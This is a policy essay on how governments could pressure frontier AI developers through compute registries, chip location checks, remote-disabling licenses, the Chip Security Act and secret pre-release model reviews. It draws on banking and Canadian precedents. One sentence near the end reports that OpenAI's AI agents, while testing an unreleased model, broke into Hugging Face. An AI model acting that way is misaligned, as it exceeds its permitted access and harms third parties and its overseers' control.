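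Counting capacity has a clear advantage over counting operations in a single training run, because better algorithms don't help a large customer stay under the limit. A company that buys as much compute as Anthropic will exceed any plausible capacity limit even if each of its models stays below 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan's figures are therefore strong evidence against a rule that reports individual training runs, but much weaker evidence against one that identifies big customers. However, a capacity limit can't distinguish a company building a dangerous model from one running a popular and harmless model.

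Heim and colleagues suggest adding other signs of risk to the compute threshold, such as biological training data, the model's design, or how freely the model can act without supervision. These would make the rule better targeted, but they would require providers to learn things they can't see today. They would also give officials more room for judgment about whom to investigate, whereas a compute threshold, though crude, treats everyone above it alike.

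### What happened with banks

For decades, governments have required banks to identify their customers, and advocates of know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud providers use banking as their model. Banking also shows what officials can do when intermediaries have identified their customers and are afraid of regulators.

In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, a campaign to cut fraudulent merchants off from the banks that handled their payments. It sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment processors under a 1989 law that allows civil penalties for fraud affecting a bank. Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina settled for $1.2 million in January 2014. The department did not order banks to drop lawful customers. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many banks, had published a list of about 30 kinds of merchant that it associated with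 high-risk activity. The list included payday lenders and ammunition sellers alongside Ponzi schemes, so a cautious bank could conclude that it was safer to drop lawful merchants of the listed kinds too.

The FDIC withdrew the list in July 2014, after Republicans on the House Oversight Committee accused the Justice Department of cutting legitimate businesses off from banks. The department's ethics office found no professional misconduct in 2015, and the department confirmed in August 2017 that the operation was over. Payday lenders had meanwhile sued the FDIC and other regulators. A federal judge let their due process claim go ahead in 2015 but refused them a preliminary injunction in 2017. The FDIC settled in 2019, acknowledging that some of its employees had treated payday lenders in ways inconsistent with its policies. The evidence that officials set out to punish lawful businesses is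 mixed, but the lawsuit shows much more clearly that a lender could lose its bank account and spend five years in court without a ruling on whether the pressure was legal.

The Supreme Court has since held unanimously, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), that a regulator may not coerce financial companies into cutting ties with a group in order to punish its speech. A developer cut off by its cloud provider for criticizing the government could cite that ruling if it could show that the government was behind the cutoff.

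On February 14, 2022, Canada's government invoked the Emergencies Act against truckers and others who had blockaded central Ottawa and several border crossings to protest pandemic rules. An order issued the next day told banks to stop dealing with anyone taking part, directly or indirectly, and to report those people's assets to the police or the intelligence service. The banks needed no court order and could not be sued if they complied in good faith. Police supplied names, and financial institutions froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. The government ended the emergency on February 23.

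Reviewers disagreed about whether this was lawful. A public inquiry under Justice Paul Rouleau concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal standard for declaring an emergency, though he criticized the lack of a clear way for people to get their accounts unfrozen. The freeze lasted about a week, and the first ruling against it came almost two years later, in January 2024. The Federal Court found that the declaration was unreasonable and that the financial order had authorized unconstitutional searches and seizures, partly because it set no objective standard for choosing whose accounts to freeze. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026.

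An AI developer is in some ways safer from being cut off than a protester or a payday lender. It has lawyers, and the public would notice an outage within minutes. A cloud provider would also lose billions of dollars in revenue by dropping it, whereas a bank loses very little when it drops a small merchant. Cloud providers know less about the purpose of a customer's work than banks know about a customer's payments, so they would struggle to cut off a whole category of lawful but unpopular use the way banks could cut off payday lending.

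In other ways the developer is more exposed than a bank customer. The United States has thousands of banks but only a few companies that can supply tens of thousands of advanced chips, and those companies are large government contractors. The money in a frozen account is still there when the freeze ends, but a developer whose service is down for a week may permanently lose customers. The risk also depends on whether a developer owns its data centers. Google does, so closing a cloud account would not threaten it, but a developer that rents all its computing power could lose its whole business.

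Canadian police had to identify the protesters before the banks could act. Officials don't need a registry to identify frontier model developers, and could already pressure one by calling its cloud providers. A registry would mainly show them which sites each of these developers depends on and how much spare capacity it has elsewhere. Registration is riskier for a small developer, because officials might not otherwise know it exists and few people would notice if its account were closed.

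## Chip location checks and remote disabling

A compute registry shows where a chip was when its owner last filed a report, but a smuggler can move the chip the next day. Location verification lets a regulator or manufacturer check where the chip is without sending an inspector. Location restriction would stop the chip from working outside permitted places, and an operating license could stop it wherever it is. Manufacturers already use location verification on some AI chips, but location restriction and operating licenses are still proposals.

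The case for all three starts with smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill of that name, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were still being smuggled, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Smuggled chips usually pass through several countries and companies, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that BIS has far too few resources to trace them.

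### Timing a chip's reply

To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known address sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back, and the server measures how long this took. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 kilometers of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables don't run straight and every router on the way adds a delay. The owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look nearer than it is, because signals have a maximum speed.

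Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Singapore but has sent them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. A reply from Shenzhen to a server in Singapore takes at least 26 milliseconds, so the chips would fail a test that requires a reply within 10 milliseconds. The check depends on how well the chip protects its key, because a buyer who extracted the key could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer for the chip.

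Estimates of the method's accuracy differ. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* reports that former engineer Tim Fist said it would identify the country a chip is in. The Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's figure of about 20 miles at best. To place a chip within 20 miles, a server would need a reply in about a third of a millisecond, so it would have to be within 20 miles of the chip. Each additional tenth of a millisecond adds 10 kilometers to the chip's possible distance from the server. Checks accurate to 20 miles need many servers, but a few are enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen.

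Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). Two sources said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses something similar to guard its own AI chips against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, already monitors more than 100,000 data center chips. It estimates their location from signal delays and from data that the servers report about themselves, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

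A location check shows an official roughly where a chip is but gives them no way to stop it. This adds little to what officials know about a frontier developer, whose largest sites are already easy to spot. False alarms are a greater risk. The server can't distinguish a chip on a slow network connection from one that has moved too far away, and an official could use a false alarm as a pretext to delay a critic's next shipment.

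### Refusing to work in the wrong place

Location restriction, also called geofencing, adds a lock to the location check. The chip's firmware, built-in software that runs before anything the user installs, would let the chip work only if a trusted server had recently confirmed that it was in a permitted place. Some farm machinery already has locks of this kind. In 2022, Russian soldiers took tractors and combine harvesters from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. The dealer tracked some of them by satellite to Chechnya and locked them remotely.

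Designers have to decide what happens when the server can't reach the chip. If the chip keeps working, a smuggler can evade the controls by unplugging the network cable. If it stops, a broken cable can shut down a hospital's computers or a lawful training run. A grace period of a few days or weeks reduces both problems, and the chip then runs on a permission that expires unless the server renews it.

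How much power this gives an official depends on who keeps the list of permitted places and how finely it distinguishes among users. With a single national list and location checks accurate to within 20 to 50 miles, an official who removed one developer's data center would also shut down its neighbors', and several powerful companies would complain. But export licenses already name the buyer and destination of particular shipments, so a designer might well give each chip its own list. An official could then stop one company's chips without affecting identical chips nearby.

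### Permission that runs out

An operating license makes a chip stop working unless it receives a message, so a smuggler who blocks messages or keeps the chip off the internet only brings the shutdown closer. The more obvious off-switch, a stop signal sent to the chip, would work on an honest owner, but a smuggler could defeat it by the same methods.

In a typical design, the authority signs a short file that specifies one chip and how long it may run. The chip checks the signature before it runs at full speed. The file can arrive over the internet or on a memory stick, so the scheme also works in data centers that are cut off from outside networks. To enforce the time limit, the chip needs a clock that its owner can't turn back or a counter of the work it has done.

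Two reports in January 2024 brought the idea into American policy debate. One was *Secure, Governable Chips*, which Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They proposed secure modules on chips that could enforce operating licenses. They argued that leading chips already contained much of the necessary hardware and that the scheme needed no secret monitoring or backdoor. But they said manufacturers would have to strengthen this hardware before anyone relied on it against an owner determined to break it.

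*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND, described a similar scheme called "offline licensing", meant to make it safe to export chips that the rules otherwise blocked. It also proposed a "fixed set", in which each chip could exchange data at high speed only with a small group of others chosen in advance. A buyer could use the group but couldn't combine many groups into a supercomputer. The fixed set guards better against repurposing because nobody has to renew anything after the sale, so a later government gains no hold over the buyer.

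The length of an operating license determines how quickly a refusal to renew idles a company's chips. If the authority staggers the expiry dates evenly and then stops renewing one company's licenses, the share of the company's chips that are idle after *t* days is *t* divided by the license length in days.

| License length | 10% of chips idle | Half idle | All idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 9 days | 45 days | 90 days |
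| 30 days | 3 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| 7 days | 17 hours | 3.5 days | 7 days |

If renewals stopped, a developer with 100,000 chips would lose about 1,100 a day under 90-day licenses and about 14,300 a day under 7-day licenses. It would be in trouble well before half the chips had stopped, because it promises its customers a working service and has few chips to spare. Under 90-day licenses, half would stop in 45 days, and a judge could probably hear an emergency request in that time. Under 7-day licenses, half would stop in three and a half days, and the company might have to give in before a judge could act.

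Shortening a chip's license from 90 days to seven would do little more to deter smuggling, because a smuggler who gets 90 days of use from a chip with a five-year useful life already gets only about 5 percent of its value. The better argument for short licenses is that a malicious group might already be training or running a dangerous model, and a 90-day license might not expire until the harm was done. But a mechanism that lets a regulator stop such a group within days would also let it stop a lawful company that quickly.

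Expiring permission would also appeal to an official who wants to punish a company. A stop signal has to be sent by a particular person at a particular time, but an official can let permission expire by leaving a renewal unsigned, then blame a backlog. An honest authority could cause the same damage by accident if a cyberattack or a budget dispute closed the office that issues renewals. Some later designs, such as FlexHEG, try to protect users from the authority as well as the authority from users.

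### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and a group of House members introduced in May 2025, is the main American attempt to require location checks. Its cosponsor Bill Foster, a former chip designer, had first planned a stronger bill, which he told Reuters would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up.

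The original U.S. House text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) left out the start-up lock but gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before companies exported them. Licensed exporters would have to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with. Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, which would amount to a compute registry for exports.

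The original text could still have led to a disabling requirement. It required Commerce to study further mechanisms within a year, including checks on what chips were computing and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the Secretary of Commerce found any of these mechanisms appropriate, the department would have to require them within two years, with no further vote in Congress. The permitted aims included any national security or foreign policy objective that the Secretary considered appropriate, which could have covered almost any use.

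Later versions are narrower. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a substitute text from July, added inspections and company attestations as alternatives to timed replies. The 2026 text omits the study of workload checks and of ways to modify chips. According to the Action Fund, the bill also says it must not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

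The Action Fund calls this clause an explicit ban, which overstates the words it quotes. Under that wording, the law doesn't require a kill switch, but officials might still be able to demand one under another law, and a manufacturer might be able to install one by choice. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that disable a chip "without due process", which is a different protection. A plain prohibition covering every export license that Commerce issues would remove the uncertainty.

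The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the effort had become more urgent the week before, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, and Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on December 3. The agreed version would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). It was not yet law on December 5, but Congress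 has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

The bill concerns chips in foreign countries, so it would not affect an American developer that keeps all its chips in the United States. An American developer that rents data centers in Malaysia or Brazil would depend on its suppliers to pass the checks there.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in way to disable a chip is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. It says companies should fix weaknesses and never create them. Nvidia's chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, where a false shutdown could kill someone. The post compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

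The security argument against remote disabling is strong when chips obey a stop signal, because anyone who stole the signing key could halt every chip at once. It is weaker when chips need an operating license, because a thief with that key could keep smuggled chips running but couldn't stop anyone else's. To cause a shutdown, an attacker would have to find a firmware flaw or block renewals until licenses expired, and long licenses would give engineers time to respond. The danger to scanners and radar depends on which chips a rule covers. The Chip Security Act applies to advanced chips under export control, and CSIS notes that a draft excluded consumer hardware.

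Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have held copies of the keys so that it could read messages. Nvidia is right that researchers found serious flaws and that the backdoor put people off using it. But the best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. This suggests that a chip control's targets may escape it while everyone else stays subject to it.

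The Action Fund replies that most of this criticism doesn't apply to the bill. Software that times a reply can't slow a chip down or see what it is computing, and a chip that failed the check would keep working as before. Manufacturers could add the feature with a software update, using the connections through which chips already prove that nobody has altered them. Companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

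The Action Fund is right on the narrow technical point, and Nvidia's post does not refute it, because Nvidia argues there against kill switches and says little about location checks. The Action Fund is less convincing when it uses Nvidia's remark that software under the user's control is not a backdoor. If buyers must run the software to get chips, they control it mostly in name.

Nvidia's policy has since changed in this way. The 2025 post defended monitoring software that customers used with their "knowledge and consent". On November 30, 2026, under scrutiny in Washington over smuggling, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia.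 He called the new American rules another hurdle for honest buyers, but said his company would gladly adopt the tool if that helped it get approval. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start.

### Buyers who would depend on Washington

A foreign buyer of a chip that needs an operating license would own the hardware but could use it only as long as another government consented. The US government might consent for years and then refuse during a tariff dispute. Buyers have some reason to fear this. In March 2025, after a public argument between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, the US government suspended Ukrainian accounts on a program that supplied commercial satellite images and stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. It resumed intelligence sharing on March 11, when Ukraine accepted a proposed ceasefire.

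China has already used the prospect of American controls against Nvidia. On July 31, 2025, the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking and said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that there was one, and its blog post followed within days of the summons.

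The episode is poor evidence that the chips contained anything hidden, because China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. It is better evidence of the commercial cost, since the proposals alone gave a foreign regulator grounds to question the product before Congress had passed anything. When congressional leaders moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other export measures into the defense bill in July 2026, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

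The Action Fund argues that location checks would help American exporters. Without them, the US government must either tolerate smuggling or block sales to whole regions, and blocked buyers turn to China. This is a reasonable argument for location checks, because a buyer who passes them keeps a chip that nobody can switch off. It doesn't apply to operating licenses, which would make an ally's data centers depend on American goodwill for as long as they operated. The bill also doesn't guarantee that exporters would benefit. Its original text only asked Commerce to recommend looser rules for chips with the new mechanisms, and BIS's November 2026 rule tightened licensing for five countries while the bill was still pending.

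### Whether tracking leads to disabling

Location checks would make remote disabling easier to add. They require a secret key in each chip, firmware that the owner can't easily alter, and a server that the chip trusts. An expiring operating license requires all three, plus a reliable clock or counter, an office to issue the licenses, and an instruction in the firmware to stop the chip when its license runs out.

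Parts of the chip industry already use similar locks. Nvidia's software for sharing one chip among several virtual computers slows down if it can't obtain a license. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced chipmaking machines in Taiwan if China invaded. These locks enforce commercial licenses or serve as wartime precautions, and no AI chip on the market is known to need a government's permission to keep running.

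Such a lock is much harder to secure against the chip's owner than to write. In 2021, Nvidia released gaming cards that roughly halved their speed when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia soon mistakenly published a driver that removed the limit, and by 2022 programmers had found ways around it. A smuggler with thousands of expensive chips and a workshop would have more to gain from breaking a lock than the miners did. Serious proposals therefore call for new hardware, which Ansari's sources expect to take years.

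But a government that wanted to coerce a lawful developer wouldn't need a lock that strong. A frontier company wouldn't break into its own chips, because it would lose its warranty and its supplier, and might face prosecution. A crude lock added by a firmware update could therefore work on Anthropic or OpenAI even if it were nearly useless against smugglers. An off-switch that works reliably against criminals is still years of engineering away, but that delay protects these companies much less than it protects criminals.

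The political record is more reassuring. Foster's plan for a start-up lock was dropped before the bill was introduced, the study of ways to modify chips was removed from its text, and the committee voted 42 to 0 for a bill about locating chips. If tracking were leading steadily to disabling, the bill should have grown stronger as it gained support, but so far it has grown weaker. The change to Fleet Intelligence shows how a voluntary tool can become a condition of sale without a vote, but Nvidia made only monitoring compulsory. A large smuggling case that location checks detected but could not stop would test lawmakers' restraint, because they would know where the chips were but have no way to turn them off.

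## Model licensing and government approval before release

A government can keep a new model off the market by requiring its developer to get permission before release, even if the government can't switch off the developer's chips. Model licensing would make that requirement law. No American law required such permission in 2026, but in June OpenAI withheld its most capable model from the public until the Trump administration agreed to a full release.

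### Why waiting is expensive

By the time a developer asks for approval, it has already paid to train and test the model. Ball (2026), in *What Should Be Done*, writes that developers recoup a significant share of this cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Dean Ball had advised the Trump White House on AI and was about to join OpenAI, so he had an interest in the argument, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose a model earns its profit evenly over the 120 days before a rival matches it. Then

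share of profit lost = days of delay ÷ 120

and a 30-day wait costs a quarter of the profit. If the rival had to wait 30 days too, most of that loss would disappear, because the profitable period would end later as well. Delay therefore does the most damage when it falls on one company alone. Meanwhile the bills keep arriving. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, compute and infrastructure cost about $770 million a week, although much of that serves customers of models already on sale.

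The official loses almost nothing by waiting. As with an unrenewed chip license, nobody has to refuse openly. An official who wants something from the company can send another list of questions, or explain that a colleague is still reading the test results. A company thinking only of money would give way whenever the demand cost less than the delay it expected:

largest concession worth making = expected weeks of further delay × profit lost per week

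A developer that loses $100 million each week it waits for approval, and expects to wait three more weeks, would save money by accepting a government demand that costs it $200 million, even if the demand has nothing to do with safety.

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, describes how one administration might ask a developer to show that its model won't help build a cyberweapon, and a later one might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel, an analyst at a free-market think tank, cites China, which began registering algorithms in 2022 and extended the requirement to public generative AI services in 2023. Chinese regulators came to withhold approval until a model's answers conformed to "core socialist values." China is a good example of the power that approval gives regulators, but a weaker example of demands changing over time, because its 2023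 rules already required AI services to uphold those values.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) provides a closer American parallel. Skydance needed the FCC's consent to take over Paramount, the owner of CBS, because the deal transferred broadcast licenses. The FCC judges such deals by the "public interest", a standard broad enough to make almost any condition look relevant. A year after the companies announced the deal in July 2024, Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the editing of a CBS interview. Paramount said that the settlement had nothing to do with the merger. Skydance then promised the FCC that it would appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS and would have no diversity programs. The FCC approved the deal two days later.

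Officials can hurt themselves by overusing this power. Ball points out that investors in data centers are counting on a nearly worldwide market, and that nobody builds a $100 billion data center to serve a hundred approved companies. A long halt across the industry would damage an economy that the administration wants credit for, though delaying one company by a few weeks carries much less risk for officials.

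### Executive Order 14409

The White House became interested in reviewing models after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Trump was due to sign an order in May but called off the ceremony. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes that draft as a voluntary scheme giving the government access to models up to 90 days before wider release. The companies objected to the length, and the version Trump signed on June 2 cut it to 30 days.

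*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a three-step process. First, the NSA measures a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, and the agency's director decides whether it is a "covered frontier model." The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days. Finally, the developer and the government select "trusted partners" that get the model early, to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure.

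The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Just Security points out that the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have exclusive access. A developer could therefore meet every deadline in the order and still have no date for a public launch.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the secret threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on it. The firm also considered it significant that Trump gave the decision to an intelligence agency rather than to the civilian National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Foreign developers in particular might hesitate to give an American intelligence agency an unreleased model. Secrecy has a purpose, since a published test of hacking ability could help attackers and let developers train their models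 to pass it. But it also leaves a developer unable to show that officials applied the threshold differently to a rival.

Trump's order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement," so officials cannot treat the order itself as a source of such power. But a later clause expressly preserves whatever authority agencies have under existing law. On June 12, ten days after the signing, BIS used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, so developers invited to volunteer under the order knew that the government could also act without their consent.

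### The GPT-5.6 release

Two weeks later, OpenAI had a new series of models ready. On June 26, it announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, it would release the models first to a small group of trusted partners. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the models to everyone that day.

The government had a plausible security reason for asking. OpenAI described Sol, the largest of the three models, as its most capable yet for cybersecurity. On one test of exploiting software flaws, Sol was competitive with an earlier version of Mythos while producing about a third as much text. But OpenAI had also judged that Sol was below the "critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety policy. In tests on the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete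 working attack on its own.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes them as around 20 government-approved organizations, and *Washington Clears GPT-5.6*, relaying a report in Quartz, says federal officials cleared each one. If officials had to clear each partner, rather than just being told whom OpenAI had chosen, they could decide which businesses got the best tools first. OpenAI didn't publish the list, so other companies couldn't find out whether a competitor was on it.

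OpenAI complied but objected publicly, saying such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. It said it accepted the process because cooperation looked like the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, which is how one would expect a company to reason when someone else controls its launch date.

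On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The wait lasted 12 days, a tenth of the profitable period in the example above. The government maintained that OpenAI had never needed its approval.

OpenAI had better relations with the administration than Anthropic did and still had to wait to release its model, which suggests that officials were concerned about a class of models. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, writes that people had wondered since June 12 whether officials were singling out Anthropic. Nobody has reported that officials asked OpenAI for anything unrelated to security. Nobody outside the process has explained what changed between June 26 and July 8 to make the model fit for release, so other developers could learn from the episode only that they should contact the government before a launch.

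### The unpublished August framework

The order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, and they reportedly met that deadline. On August 4 the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. The White House has refused to publish the framework, although the order makes only the benchmarking secret and officials acknowledged that the framework itself was unclassified. One official told Axios, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

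Most public information comes from people briefed by officials. The table combines the order's text with their accounts in Nolan's article and in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

| Subject | Known or reported | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks | What "state of the art" and "national security risk" mean |
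| Timing | Up to 30 days of government access, with models as close to launch as possible | Whether officials can extend or restart a review |
| Handling | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access | Whether a developer can keep using the model internally |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the government | Who makes the final decision, and who hears complaints |
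| Trusted partners | The government and the developer choose them together | The criteria, the names, and whether foreign governments qualify |

Asking for models close to launch makes technical sense, because an early version may differ from the one the public gets. It also brings the government in when the developer is under pressure to release, having spent the most and with customers waiting. The limits on employees' access could add to that pressure. Nolan reads them as applying to the developer's own staff. If that is right, a review would interrupt research as well as sales, since developers use unreleased models to help build the next ones.

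Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says that the White House had put no single office in charge of the reviews. The National Cyber Director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce were leading them together. Sharing the work makes it harder for one vindictive official to act alone, but it also lets each official blame another for a delay.

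Officials exempted open-weight models from review, even though a developer can't recall one after release. The exemption covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, whose developers probably wouldn't have submitted them to the NSA voluntarily anyway. It also lets an American developer avoid review by publishing its model's weights. Nolan reports that some smaller developers nonetheless fear the exemption, because customers may prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

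Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. Its lawyers told the court in the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (Protect Democracy, 2026) that three weeks had passed without any records. On September 9, 28 organizations asked Trump to release the framework in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, but accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions. The White House had still not published it when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reviewed the gaps on October 13, and no publication had been reported by early December.

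American policy remained formally voluntary. On September 30, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes this as continued self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But in December VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which is hard to reconcile with that description. The report is the best public evidence that a government review can end in rejection, though it doesn't identify the models or the reasons.

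### Why critics call it licensing

A conventional license has a published standard, a decision by a named authority, and a penalty for acting without permission. Critics say the American system has the decision and the threat of a penalty but no published standard. In June, Ball wrote that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval, and predicted that officials would therefore keep refusing it. OpenAI received clearance 12 days later, contrary to his prediction, but officials still hadn't made the requirements public.

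People who rarely agree on regulation share this objection. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Fortune in August that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Adam Conner of the Democratic-leaning Center for American Progress makes the same charge in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, out of concern about Trump's record of retaliation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls the administration's approach "the worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact. Thierer wants less regulation, while many safety advocates want a stricter system with public rules.

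Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's CSET, calls the arrangement "soft compliance" in Gao's report. In her view, a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model is a security risk. The export-control order and OpenAI's concession both support her view. A developer releasing a covered model over the government's objection without consequences would be evidence against it, but no such case is publicly known. Developers have kept releasing models since August, but the secrecy makes it impossible to tell which of them went through review or what officials asked for.

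Companies may cooperate for their own reasons, which weakens the critics' case. OpenAI wanted the government as a partner in writing the framework, and Just Security argues that large developers gain from rules they help to write. According to Gao, Anthropic favors mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous releases. Cooperation by such companies doesn't prove that they were afraid. OpenAI's statement is better evidence of pressure because the company said it disliked the process and was going along with it to get its models released sooner.

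### The case for voluntary testing

The security argument for early access is that a model able to find unknown software flaws helps whoever uses it first. If hospitals, banks and utilities get it a few weeks before criminals do, they can find and repair some of their own flaws. The order mentions rural hospitals and community banks, which have few security experts. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a neutral briefing for Congress, compares the models to lasers and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and says that early review may help detect vulnerabilities and potential abuse sooner. The NSA also knows things about foreign hackers that private testers don't.

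Several critics accept that the danger is real. Ball calls the administration's security concerns legitimate, and the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way.

Voluntary testing has also been tried. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the Commerce Department's testing center, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to models before release since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. Loesel recommends these tests as the alternative to a White House veto, because they give the government early warning without control over the launch. The agreements show that companies will share models when refusal carries no obvious penalty. But Ball wrote in June that CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Mythos, and that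 senior officials had fired its new director within days. The administration was sidelining the office with the most experience of voluntary testing while building a new voluntary system around the NSA.

Voluntary review also has safety drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service notes that it leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks. The review can also come too late. During the summer, OpenAI's AI agents testing an unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's researchers traced the behavior to early May, long before any launch, so a review of nearly finished models would probably have missed it.

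Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) advised the White House in May to review developers rather than individual models, because a system's abilities depend on its surrounding software and computing power as well as the model. Ball reaches the same conclusion and would have government-licensed private auditors inspect companies continuously. This arrangement would reduce the government leverage described here, because no official would have to act before each launch. But a dispute could do a company more harm, since losing its certification could cost it customers for everything it sells.

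### Early access for one party

The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical in which the administration secretly makes the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. Nobody has reported such a case, including before the November 2026 midterms. The hypothetical is still a useful test of the rules because the motive is obvious and the two organizations have nearly identical claims to early access.

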